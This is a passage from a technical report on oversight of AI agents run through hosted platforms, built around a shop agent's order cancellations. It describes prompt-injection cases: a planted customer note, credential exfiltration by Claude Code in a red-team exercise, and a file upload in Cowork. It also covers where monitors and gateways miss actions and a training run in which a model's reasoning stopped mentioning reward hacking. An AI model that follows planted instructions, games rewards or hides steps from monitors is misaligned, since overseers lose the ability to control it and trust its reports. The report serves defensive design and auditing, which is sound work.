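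Execution therefore moves back to the developer. The shop can record which files a script opens and which hosts it contacts, whereas the event stream shows only the command and its output. It can also block connections with its own firewall. If the shop wrote its own worker, it could refuse a command before running it, or remove a planted instruction from the output before posting it. Anthropic supplies ready-made workers, but developers who use the service through Google Cloud have to write their own.

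MCP calls don't automatically take this route. Anthropic offers a tunnel that lets its service reach MCP servers inside a private network, and treats it as independent of where the sandbox runs. If the shop hosted its own sandbox but left `cancel_order` as an MCP tool, the cancellation would still go from Anthropic to the order system without passing through the worker. The shop can route it through the worker by having the worker offer the order system's functions as custom tools.

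The developer also takes on the security of the machine. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the developer responsible for the sandbox's software, hardening and network access, and Anthropic doesn't inspect them. A badly configured sandbox could be less secure than the hosted one. For example, Anthropic warns against keeping the main API key on the worker's machine, where the agent's own commands could read it.

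Cloudflare and other companies sell sandboxes that take over some of this work. Cloudflare's version can limit the domains an agent reaches and run the developer's code on each outgoing request. These checks would catch a script contacting the order system even if nobody could tell from the script's name that it did so. The developer then depends on two companies, one for the loop and another for the sandbox.

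### What moves back when the developer runs the whole service

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers run the entire Managed Agents service. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer operates the server, its database and the workers. Model calls can go to Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the customer's own gateway.

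| | Fully hosted | Self-hosted sandbox | Self-hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Developer |
| Sandbox | Anthropic | Developer | Developer |
| Session log | Anthropic | Anthropic | Developer |
| Stored credentials | Anthropic | Anthropic | Developer |
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or a cloud company |

Cornelißen (2026) went through the documentation for this version and reports, in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, that it consists of a server program called `cma-server`, a PostgreSQL database and the workers, with ready-made installation packages. Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. The interface is the same as in the hosted service, so the shop's approval program should need little change, but the shop would have to recreate its agents on the new server.

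The shop could now stop the harness directly, query every event in its own database and decide how long to keep them. It would still be running Anthropic's program with Anthropic's checkpoints, so in that respect the arrangement is closer to an agent SDK than to a loop the shop wrote itself. The log would also be weaker evidence, because the shop could edit individual events on its own database server. In the hosted service, the shop can delete a session, but the log is append-only and Anthropic holds it.

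Anthropic keeps some control if the customer uses its model service directly. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, found that every call to this service carries identifiers for the session, agent and environment, which the customer can't turn off. The identifiers contain no names or content, but Anthropic can use them to attribute usage to a particular agent. Calls through another company's model service don't carry them.

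Vonk also points out a default that could affect testing. If a safety classifier declines a request, another Claude model, possibly a less capable one, may answer it. The developer gets no alert, and the change shows up only when someone reads the session afterwards. The shop might therefore have tested how one model handles instructions planted in customers' notes, while a different model proposes the cancellation. The shop can turn this fallback off, but some requests will then go unanswered.

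Cornelißen lists scheduled runs and webhooks (automatic notices to another program) among the features missing from the beta, and reports that the customer has to approve each MCP server, code host and web tool in advance. The approval requirement probably helps oversight, because nobody can connect a new service by accident. The agent's shell has all the rights of the worker that runs it, so agents with different levels of trust need separate installations.

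The terms may also require a quick response to safety problems. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) reports that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, citing a headline in the technology publication The New Stack. A small shop with nobody on duty at night would struggle to meet that deadline. For a shop that size, the hosted service with a custom cancellation tool gives most of the control it needs without a server to maintain.

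### Hosted agents from other companies

A "hosted" service can mean either that the provider writes and runs the loop or that it runs a loop the developer wrote. In the second case, the developer's own checks remain in place, although they run on the provider's machines.

OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 2026, is of the first kind. It runs the Codex harness, and 鲍 reports in *OpenAI推出Agents API公测版，将Codex底层基础设施向开发者开放* that it supports custom functions, MCP and web search. It compacts long histories automatically, runs tool calls in parallel and can divide a task among subagents. The developer can use OpenAI's sandboxes or those of partners such as Cloudflare and Vercel. For the $1,200 order, a custom function is again the obvious choice, because it should leave the cancellation in the shop's code.

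The Codex harness is open source, so the shop can read how it handles compaction and tool calls. But OpenAI runs and updates the service, and the shop can't inspect its servers to confirm which code they run. The public code is a good guide to which checks exist, but the shop should still test them on the service itself. Claude Managed Agents doesn't offer the same view of its harness code.

Amazon offered both kinds by late 2025. In Bedrock Agents, Amazon runs the loop. The developer can have Amazon call a cloud function directly, or choose "return control", which sends the proposed action and its arguments to the developer's application. Return control works like Anthropic's custom tools and suits the $1,200 cancellation. The developer can also require the user to confirm an action. Amazon's newer AgentCore hosts agents that developers write with a framework of their choice, so the shop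 could deploy its LangGraph program with the `ask` node intact.

Google's Agent Engine was the second kind in late 2025. It ran agents that developers had written with Google's ADK, LangGraph or another framework. A before-tool callback in ADK could look up the amount and refuse the third cancellation, just as it would on the shop's own server. The shop would also have to store the session between the request and the employee's answer, in either Google's session service or its own database. Developers had more control over each call than they do with Claude Managed Agents, but had to write more of the checks themselves.

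Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service offered both kinds in late 2025. For agents that the developer defined only through instructions and tools, Microsoft ran the loop. The developer could keep `cancel_order` as a function in their own application, or use an MCP tool, which needed approval by default. Foundry's guardrails screen for harmful content and attacks, so the shop would still need its own check for orders above $500. For agents with custom code, Microsoft ran a container that the developer supplied, and the shop could keep its own middleware inside it.

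| Service | Who writes the loop | A suitable place for the $500 check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Custom tool, or approval of an MCP call |
| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI | Custom function |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Amazon | Action that returns control |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Developer | The developer's own loop |
| Google Agent Engine | Developer | ADK callback or framework pause |
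| Microsoft Foundry, agents defined by settings | Microsoft | Function, or approval of an MCP call |
| Microsoft Foundry, agents in containers | Developer | The developer's own middleware |

These companies change their services quickly, and the descriptions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are about a year old, so a buyer should check the current defaults. The company that sends the bill may not run the loop, because Anthropic also sells Managed Agents through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A shop that bought it there would log in with its cloud account, but if the order system were an MCP tool, the shop would still need Anthropic's permission policies to pause the $1,200 cancellation.

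## What can a check outside the loop see and stop?

The checks described so far depend on whoever runs the loop, or on hooks and settings its author supplied. But an agent's action has to leave the harness before it can change anything. The $1,200 cancellation may be sent by a script on some computer, and it travels over a network to the shop's order system. Whoever controls the computer, the network or the order system can put a check there without changing the harness.

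| Control | Who can install it | What it can read | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the order system | Whoever runs the order system | The order, its amount and the caller's key | Any cancellation above the limit |
| Tool gateway | Whoever sets the tools' addresses | Tool names, arguments and results | Calls that pass through it |
| Credential broker | Whoever holds the key and controls outgoing traffic | The requests to which it adds the key | Requests that need the key |
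| Sandbox with network limits | Whoever runs the sandbox | File paths and the names of outside hosts | File access and connections |
| Operating-system monitoring | The machine's administrator | Programs, files and connections | Some actions, if the monitor can also block |

### A limit in the order system

The $500 limit on the agent's key has so far been only a backup. The order system enforces it by rejecting any larger cancellation made with the key, whether the request comes from a self-written loop, an SDK, a framework or a hosted agent. The employee can still cancel the $1,200 order under her own login.

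In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) designs a similar rule for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. An agent might change how many copies of a program are running, and setting the number to zero would shut the program down. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid changing the number, but they can't forbid only zero. The design therefore adds a rule to the server that processes all such changes and enforces the same rule at a gateway in front of the tools. The gateway has more context and can block the request earlier, while the server's rule still applies if an agent steals a key and bypasses the gateway. The shop also needs a rule that checks the amount, because a plain permission to cancel orders would cover every order.

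The order system can also keep a running total across all agents and sessions. If ten sessions each cancelled five $90 orders, no single session log would show the full $4,500, but the order system would record every cancellation.

A check outside the loop may not be able to identify who is making a request, though. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), when an agent works through an MCP server, the system behind that server checks only the server's identity and has no information about the agent or its intent. If the shop's employees and its agent both cancelled orders through the same MCP server, the order system couldn't apply the $500 limit to the agent alone. Separate keys for the employees and the agent would fix this. Podala Narasimha suggests tokens that identify both the user and the agent, so that a service allows only what both are permitted to do.

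Even when the request carries the right identity, the order system would accept a $90 cancellation that came from a planted instruction, because nothing about the request looks wrong. The shop also can't add rules to other companies' systems, so for refunds through an outside payment service, it has to use whatever limits that service offers.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway lets the shop apply one set of rules to many tools. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that the agent connects to in place of the MCP servers. The gateway passes permitted calls on to the real servers and returns the results. Installing it means changing an address, with no new code in the agent or the tools. The real servers accept connections only from the gateway, so the agent can't call them directly.

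For the third cancellation, the gateway receives the tool's name and the order number. It still has to look up the amount, as `check_call` did in the shop's own loop. It can then refuse the call or hold it for the employee. *Mandato* stores a held call as a pending task, so the connection doesn't have to stay open while she decides.

Podala Narasimha's gateway ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact tool and arguments and gives it an expiry time. This prevents an approval for the $1,200 order from being applied to a $900 one, as could happen in LangGraph when the list of orders changed. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and quarantines a server whose descriptions change. That would catch the renaming of `cancel_order` to `cancel_orders`, which could defeat a permission rule based on the old name. Podala Narasimha has not measured how many attacks the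 design stops or how much delay it adds.

The gateway can break like any other check. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), it fails closed, refusing an action even if the only fault is that it can't reach its evidence store. This prevents unrecorded actions, but an outage in that store would also stop the $40 cancellation. *Bounded Agents* keeps the tools' own permission checks behind the gateway, so a mistake in the gateway's rules doesn't remove all protection.

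### A gateway in front of the model

A developer can also put a proxy between the harness and the model. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that one setting sends model requests from Claude Code or the Claude Agent SDK to the developer's proxy, which receives them in readable form and passes them on.

Unlike Claude Code's hooks, the proxy receives the full prompt before each model call, so it can confirm that the $500 rule is still there. If the rule is missing, the proxy should refuse the request instead of editing the history, which can cause an error with some Claude models. It could also keep a reply that proposes the third cancellation from reaching the harness. Like the harness, the proxy can't read the model's encrypted reasoning.

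### A broker that holds the keys

A credential broker keeps the real key away from the agent, so a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it. The agent sends its request without the key, and the broker adds the key before passing the request on. In Docker's sandboxes, for example, the agent has only a stand-in value, and a proxy on the host computer supplies the real key.

Anthropic runs a broker for its hosted agents. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the sandbox contains a placeholder, which the service replaces with the real secret when a request leaves the sandbox. The developer can limit the secret to certain hosts and to request headers. If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a meaningless string.

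A broker can also cut off an agent quickly. Correcting a permission policy in Managed Agents doesn't affect sessions already running, but removing a key from the vault does. Anthropic updates credentials only periodically during a session, so the agent might still cancel an order before the next update. Revoking the key in the order system itself would be faster.

Hiding a key from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the key permits $1,200 cancellations, the broker will add it to a request for one unless the broker also checks the amount. Some programs exchange a stored secret for a temporary token. Anthropic warns that this token comes back into the sandbox unprotected, and advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

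### A sandbox with network limits

A sandbox limits what the agent's programs can reach, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic describes one set-up in which a container can reach the network only through a proxy outside it. The proxy can allow only certain domains, add credentials and log the traffic. If the order system were left off the list of allowed domains, a script in the container couldn't cancel an order, so the agent would have to use the cancellation tool.

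Blocking connections also helps against instructions that look legitimate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic's checks on the model had nothing unusual to detect. A network limit would have blocked the transfer no matter who asked for it. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such attacks, but it shows why the shop shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

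Network limits can also reduce the number of approvals. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. A sandbox that allowed file changes inside the working folder and blocked the network by default cut prompts by 84 per cent. A similar reduction would cut a shop's 13 hours of daily approvals to about two, though an agent that mostly cancels orders may benefit less than one that writes code.

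A basic network filter checks where a request is going but not what it contains. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives the agent access to everything on it, including content from other users. If the shop did allow access to the order system, a domain filter would let both the $40 and the $1,200 cancellations through. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can't read the order number unless it decrypts the traffic, which requires installing the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment.

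An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, exploited this weakness. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers. The servers couldn't detect the attack because a request from Cowork looked like one from any other customer. Anthropic added a proxy inside the sandbox that reads these requests and accepts only those with the session's own token. Anthropic now thinks of each allowed domain as permission to do everything the agent could do there.

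Filtering by type of request partly solves the problem. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only requests normally used for reading. If the shop's order system follows the usual conventions, this setting would let an agent search for orders but not cancel them. Some sites change data in response to a read request, so the shop would have to test this first.

### What the operating system records

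An administrator can monitor an agent through the operating system without the harness's cooperation. On Linux, many monitors use eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These monitors can record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and some can also block these actions. One rule in Podala Narasimha kills any sandboxed program that tries to open a credential file.

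These records show little about an action's purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a harmful one. In the shop, the monitor might record that a Python program contacted the order system, but not which order the program cancelled or whether anyone had asked for the cancellation.

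AgentSight adds the missing context by also reading the agent's exchanges with its model. It captures them at the encryption library on the agent's machine, where the text is still readable. It then matches each model reply with the activity that follows, using three clues:

- The activity comes from the agent's program or from another program that it started.
- It happens shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
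- It involves a file name, address or command that appeared in the reply.

A second model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent read the computer's user-account file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions didn't fit the task. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight would flag harmless work, so one successful test can't establish how useful its alarms would be. They also built it to detect attacks rather than block them, so the agent may have already sent the file by the time the second model finishes its analysis.

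The monitoring itself slowed Claude Code only slightly, adding between 0.4 and 4.9 per cent to the running time of three tasks, or 2.9 per cent on average. These figures exclude any delay before the second model's verdict.

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that needs live monitoring should confirm before buying that its tools can run inside the virtual machine.

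### More coverage, less meaning

A gateway can read a request to cancel a particular order, but only if that request passes through the gateway. The operating system records far more of the agent's activity but much less about what each action means. In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues measured this trade-off with guardscope, their tool for testing which actions a control checks.

They identified 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight placements for controls, including one with no control. For each placement, they worked out which routes a control there could check. The table shows three of the results and omits routes where the answer depends on the set-up.

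| Placement | Routes it can check, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Basic gateway for tool servers | 1 | The full content of each request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each program |

They then tested the placements on real systems. A program replayed the same 15 actions through an agent harness, with no model involved, so every run was identical. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action to show it was working. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. It classified each action as checked by the control, as having bypassed it, or as blocked by something else, such as a firewall.

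For the tested actions, the results matched the predictions. Each control checked only what passed through its position, and other actions took effect unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with a harness called Pi and repeated one gateway placement with a second harness, OpenClaw. The counts were the same for both, which suggests that the placement matters more than the harness.

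A well-placed check can still miss actions. ActPlane, the only kernel-level control tested, checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It didn't check the other eight because it covers only the kernel events it has hooks for. Buyers should therefore ask which events a product covers as well as where it runs.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the predictions rest on analysis alone. Also, guardscope measures a control's coverage, not the quality of its policies. A gateway that approved every $1,200 cancellation would still count as checking them all. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as the harness's own permissions and kernel-level monitoring.

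The shop can run a simpler version of this comparison every day by matching the cancellations in its order system against the decisions in its gateway's log. If a cancellation by the agent has no matching decision, either it bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to log it.

### What survives when the provider runs the loop

Moving the loop to a provider's servers affects each control differently, and the effects depend largely on whether the agent's commands also run there or stay in a sandbox the developer hosts.

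| Control | Provider runs the loop and sandbox | Provider runs the loop, developer runs the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the order system | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tool gateway | Works for tools the developer connects | Also works for traffic from the sandbox |
| Model gateway | Disappears | Disappears |
| Credential broker | Provider's vault | Developer's own proxy for commands |
| Network limits | Provider enforces the developer's settings | Developer's own firewall |
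| Operating-system monitoring | Disappears | Developer's own tools |

The limit in the order system needs no changes because every cancellation still has to reach that system. A tool gateway can also stay in place, because the provider's service connects to an MCP server at an address the developer supplies, and that can be the gateway's address. The shop should still block any connection to the order system that doesn't come from the gateway, or a script in the provider's sandbox might reach the order system directly.

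A gateway in front of the model no longer works because calls from the provider's harness to its model never leave the provider's servers. The shop can therefore no longer check each full prompt for the $500 rule, even if it hosts the sandbox. It would have to run the whole service itself to get that check back.

#### Network limits in a hosted sandbox

With a hosted sandbox, the provider enforces the network limits and the developer chooses the settings. The defaults vary, even within one company. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for the Agents API allow outbound connections by default. According to OpenAI, the containers for its hosted shell tool allow none until an administrator approves a list of domains and the developer sets a policy in the request. The second default is better for oversight because a developer can't open the network without an administrator's approval.

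Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* found that Anthropic's network limits held up under testing. But access was unrestricted by default, so the limits protected only customers who had turned them on. The sandbox could also reach some Anthropic infrastructure that wasn't on the customer's list of allowed destinations. An auditor who read only that list would therefore underestimate what the agent could reach.

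Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* recommends limited access unless the agent needs sites that nobody can list in advance. Anthropic doesn't keep versions of these settings, so a developer who changes them has to record which ones applied to each session. Without that record, the shop might not be able to tell an auditor whether the agent could have reached the order system from the sandbox on a particular day.

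#### What returns with a self-hosted sandbox

If the developer hosts the sandbox, the developer's firewall and monitoring tools work again. AgentSight's method would be less useful there because the exchanges with the model happen on the provider's side. The developer could match the sandbox's activity with the tool calls it receives, but not with the full prompts behind them.

As with MCP calls in Managed Agents, the developer's firewall doesn't cover the remote MCP servers that OpenAI's service contacts directly. For those, the shop would need a check at the MCP server or in the order system.

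Moving the sandbox in-house can even remove a limit. In Anthropic's hosted sandbox with limited access, the list of allowed hosts also applies to Claude's web search and web fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. With a self-hosted sandbox, Anthropic doesn't apply a list to these tools. A developer who makes the move for tighter control has to restrict them separately, or the agent can read pages that the old settings blocked.

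## What do third parties lose sight of?

Suppose the $1,200 order was not a duplicate after all. The employee approved the cancellation, and the customer wants to know what went wrong. The order system records who cancelled the order and when, but not why the model proposed the cancellation. The model might have confused two similar orders, or it might have followed an instruction planted in a customer's note. To find out, an investigator needs a full record of the run, and the provider may withhold parts of it.

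| What the provider may withhold | What an outsider may get instead |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | A summary, an encrypted copy or a token count |
| The inner steps of a hosted tool | The call, its status and its result |
| The history after compaction | A notice, or an encrypted summary |
| Redacted content | An empty placeholder |
| The grounds of a safety decision | A category or a short code |
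| The model's internal activity | Nothing |

Third parties usually can't see a closed model's raw reasoning or internal activity, no matter who runs the agent loop. What else they can't see depends on how much of the work the provider does.

### Open, encrypted and summarised reasoning

Open Responses allows a provider to return reasoning in three forms, in any combination, or not at all:

- **Open:** the raw text. A provider may shorten it or switch it off for safety, privacy or cost reasons.
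- **Encrypted:** data that the developer can store and send back with the next request, but can't read.
- **Summarised:** a short account that is meant to be safe to show to users.

The standard's own example shows how much a summary can leave out. A user asks where to eat in downtown Seattle. The raw reasoning favors restaurants with vegetarian choices and moderate prices. The summary includes only distance and rating, so it wouldn't explain to the user why every suggestion had a vegetarian menu. A summary of the shop's run could likewise include the model's comparison of three orders but omit the customer's note.

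The large providers all withhold the raw text of their closed models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, found this for reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which offered brief summaries instead. What else the developer gets varies by service:

| Service | Raw text | Encrypted copy | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, called directly | No | Yes | On request |
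| Claude Managed Agents | No | Not in the thinking event | Not in the thinking event |
| OpenAI's Responses API, closed models | No | Yes, by default | Can include one |
| Open-weight model on the developer's own servers | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

In Claude Managed Agents, the thinking event shows only that the agent is making progress. Anthropic also sends token counts for each model call. The investigator could learn that Claude was thinking before it proposed the third cancellation, but not what it was thinking about.

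An encrypted copy is more useful, but reading it requires both the developer, who has the data, and the provider, who has the key. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, developers who don't let OpenAI store their conversations can use the encrypted copy to continue a run. If such a developer deletes its copy, the reasoning may be lost for good. The shop should therefore keep the encrypted reasoning even though it can't read it. When a reply arrives in pieces, the shop should save the copy from the completed item, because the one in the first event may be incomplete.

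### Other gaps in the record

With hosted tools, some details reach the developer only on request. OpenAI lets developers ask for the sources of a web search, the output of code the model ran, and the results of a file search. Suppose the shop kept its rules on duplicate orders in OpenAI's file search and never asked for the results. Its log would show that the model had searched the rules, but not which passages the search returned.

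These details also come from the provider, so they don't prove what happened. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could save money by replacing a live web search with stored results, or by making up a tool's output instead of running the tool. They present no evidence that any provider has done this, but customers would find it hard to detect.

OpenAI's interface allows messages between agents to be encrypted, and OpenAI decrypts them only while running the model. If the shop's front-desk agent passed the task to an order agent this way, the investigator couldn't read the instructions the order agent received. Claude Managed Agents gives the developer events for messages between agents, so this handover would be easier to follow there.

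When either provider's compaction service replaces the original messages with a summary, the investigator can't read that summary to check whether it still contained the $500 rule. The original messages can survive in the shop's own log or in Anthropic's.

Messages in Managed Agents can also contain a redacted block, a placeholder for content that Anthropic withholds under its model policy. The block has no other fields, so the developer can't tell how much text is missing or what it was about. Anthropic rejects any user message that contains such a block, so an investigator who wanted to reuse an exported message in a test would have to remove the block first.

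Providers also give few details about their safety decisions. When OpenAI blocks an image, the error can list broad categories and the stage where the block happened, but the stage may be "unknown". For agents that operate a computer, OpenAI can return a safety check for the developer to acknowledge. The check has an identifier, but its code and explanation are optional, so a developer might have to acknowledge a warning without knowing what it was for.

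### Can outsiders measure what they can't read?

Providers that withhold a model's reasoning usually still report its length in tokens, because they charge for those tokens. The token count is one of the few facts outsiders can get about the reasoning, and several research groups have tried to check it.

Sun and colleagues compared hidden reasoning with visible answers on four OpenAI models and counted between 25 (o4-mini) and 46 (o3-mini) reasoning tokens for each answer token. At the lower ratio, about 96 per cent of the output customers paid for was hidden. These models date from 2025, so current ratios may differ.

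In August 2025, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, introduced PALACE, a method for estimating the number of hidden tokens from outside. It works in four steps:

1. The provider releases a sample of prompts and answers with the full reasoning.
2. The auditor trains a small language model on this sample to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer.
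3. For each new prompt, a second program identifies the subject and loads a version of the estimator tuned for it.
4. The auditor compares the estimate with the number of tokens on the bill.

Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. Both models' reasoning is open, so the true lengths were available. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33 per cent of the true length. The table compares PALACE's best results with a simple estimator that used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

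| Subject | PALACE, correct estimates | Lengths only, correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 68% |
| Coding | 65% | 45% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 27% |
| Medicine | 60% | 45% |

PALACE clearly learned something from the content of the prompts and answers, but outside general questions, more than a third of its estimates were wrong even by this loose standard. Errors on single prompts partly cancelled out when added together. With one of the small models, the estimated total for each subject was off by about 5 to 17 per cent. An auditor could therefore probably catch a provider that doubled its token counts, but not one that added a few per cent.

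These tests assumed that the provider supplied honest training data. *Token Inflation* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider could mislead PALACE by rewriting answers, adding words that trigger high estimates, or tampering with the training sample. CoIn, an earlier method, has the provider commit to digital fingerprints of its reasoning, which an auditor can then check. A provider could reuse or invent plausible blocks of reasoning and inflate its count to almost 16 times the true figure without being detected. *Token Inflation* concludes that a check independent of the provider ultimately requires trusted execution, in which secure hardware certifies what ran on it. The provider would have to install that hardware, so outsiders can't set up such a check alone.

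Visible text is easier to audit. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that secretly make a model's answers longer. Its test sends each question twice, the second time with an added prompt for a longer answer. The added prompt makes an honest provider's answer much longer, but it has much less effect on an answer that is already padded. On four open models, the test had an average detection rate of 85.1 per cent, with false alarms below 2 per cent.

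Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services and flagged seven. If the false-alarm rate was similar on real services, chance alone is unlikely to explain so many. But they count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one the provider made to improve quality, so the result doesn't prove that seven companies set out to overcharge.

None of these methods would settle the shop's case, because even with an exact token count, the investigator couldn't tell whether the model had followed the note.

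### How much is the missing reasoning worth?

If the model had written that it was following an instruction in a note to cancel the large order, the investigator could find the cause immediately in the raw reasoning. If the reasoning didn't mention the note, the investigator would learn much less, because a model can act on something without writing about it.

Google published evidence of this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

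| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty made the model write less about shortcuts without making it take fewer. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 36 at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

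This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it was well worth reading. But an auditor reading such a trace would also need to know how the provider had trained the model, because they couldn't detect the penalty from the text alone.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with strong control could probably leave out incriminating steps more easily. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this at release because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures it, didn't exist yet.

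The model's internal activity might reveal something missing from its written reasoning, but only the party that hosts the model can monitor that activity. If the model is closed, outsiders also can't measure how often the provider's monitors miss something.

The investigator can still test whether the note caused the cancellation without seeing the model's reasoning. The shop could rerun the case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, using a test copy of the order system. If the model proposed the cancellation in 15 runs with the note and in none without it, the note would be the likely cause. The test requires the full history and the same model version, so the shop should record both. With a hosted agent, the investigator would have to reconstruct the prompt from the event log, which makes the test less exact.

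### Why providers withhold reasoning

The main commercial reason to hide raw reasoning is that it is good training material for rival models. Anthropic's restrictions on altered histories are also meant to prevent copying. Sun and colleagues add that the text can reveal how a company's agents use tools and work together, and can help attackers get around a model's safeguards. Hiding it also protects privacy, because reasoning can repeat personal details from the prompt, which in the shop's case might include a customer's address or complaint.

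Providers have two other reasons for hiding raw reasoning that have less to do with protection. Raw reasoning is long and contains dead ends and errors, which could confuse users. Hiding it also lets a provider replace the model or its tools without changing what the customer gets. For an auditor, this second reason is a poor one, because an auditor would want to know that the model had changed.

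Withholding raw reasoning from customers could also make it more honest. A provider that showed the raw text to every customer would be tempted to train the model to make that text presentable, and Google's accidental penalty suggests the harm such training could do. This is a good argument for keeping raw reasoning out of the product, but it doesn't justify withholding it from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

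Sun and colleagues accept that providers won't publish everything. They propose that a provider create digital fingerprints of its reasoning and tool calls during the run, and later let an auditor verify selected parts. The provider then couldn't quietly rewrite the reasoning behind the $1,200 cancellation after a complaint. But the fingerprints would not reveal padding or false steps that the provider had inserted beforehand.

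### What the provider can't see

The provider loses information too when the developer runs the loop. It sees the requests to its model but not their effects. Each request contains the history so far, so the provider may receive the order system's confirmation of the third cancellation, but it doesn't learn that the order was genuine or that the customer complained. If the shop's harness crashes right after the cancellation, no further request arrives, and the provider's last record is a proposal to cancel the order.

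Orchestration frameworks can divide the information further by sending parts of a task to different providers. If the shop used an OpenAI model only to find the duplicate orders and Claude only to write to the customers, neither company would have a record of the cancellation. Someone could deliberately split a harmful task in the same way, so that each provider's classifiers screened only a harmless-looking part.

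*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, includes an example with three parties. HubSpot sells Breeze, a builder for business agents that runs on OpenAI's models. A business fills in a template and decides what triggers the agent. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the model's behaviour. With ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the harness and can see how the agent is used.

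A provider that investigates misuse of its model may therefore need the developer's records, just as the shop's investigator may need the provider's.

### What each third party can obtain

The table applies to a closed model. The security firm works for the developer, the auditor has the developer's consent, and the researcher has no help from either company.

| | Developer-written loop | Agent SDK | Orchestration framework | Provider-run loop |
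|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm | Every prompt, call and result in the developer's loop | What the hooks cover, plus prompts through a proxy | Prompts and calls, except inside nested agents | Events, and calls to the developer's own tools |
| Auditor | Whatever the developer logged | Transcripts or traces, if the developer kept them | Checkpoints and any extra logs | The provider's event log, without full prompts |
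| Researcher | Usually nothing | A copy of the SDK to test | Open code to read and test | An account, for tests from outside |
| Incident investigator | The developer's log, which the developer could have edited | The same, plus the SDK version if recorded | Checkpoints from which to restart the run | The event log, and the provider's help for the rest |
| Affected person | The outcome | The outcome | The outcome | The outcome |

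The security firm loses the most when the provider takes over the loop, but it can still protect the cancellation tool if the shop runs that tool itself.

The auditor's position is more mixed. In a dispute about whether the employee approved the third cancellation, Anthropic's event log would be better evidence than the shop's own, because the shop can't edit individual entries in Anthropic's log. But the shop's log would be better for checking what was in the prompt, because it can contain the full text.

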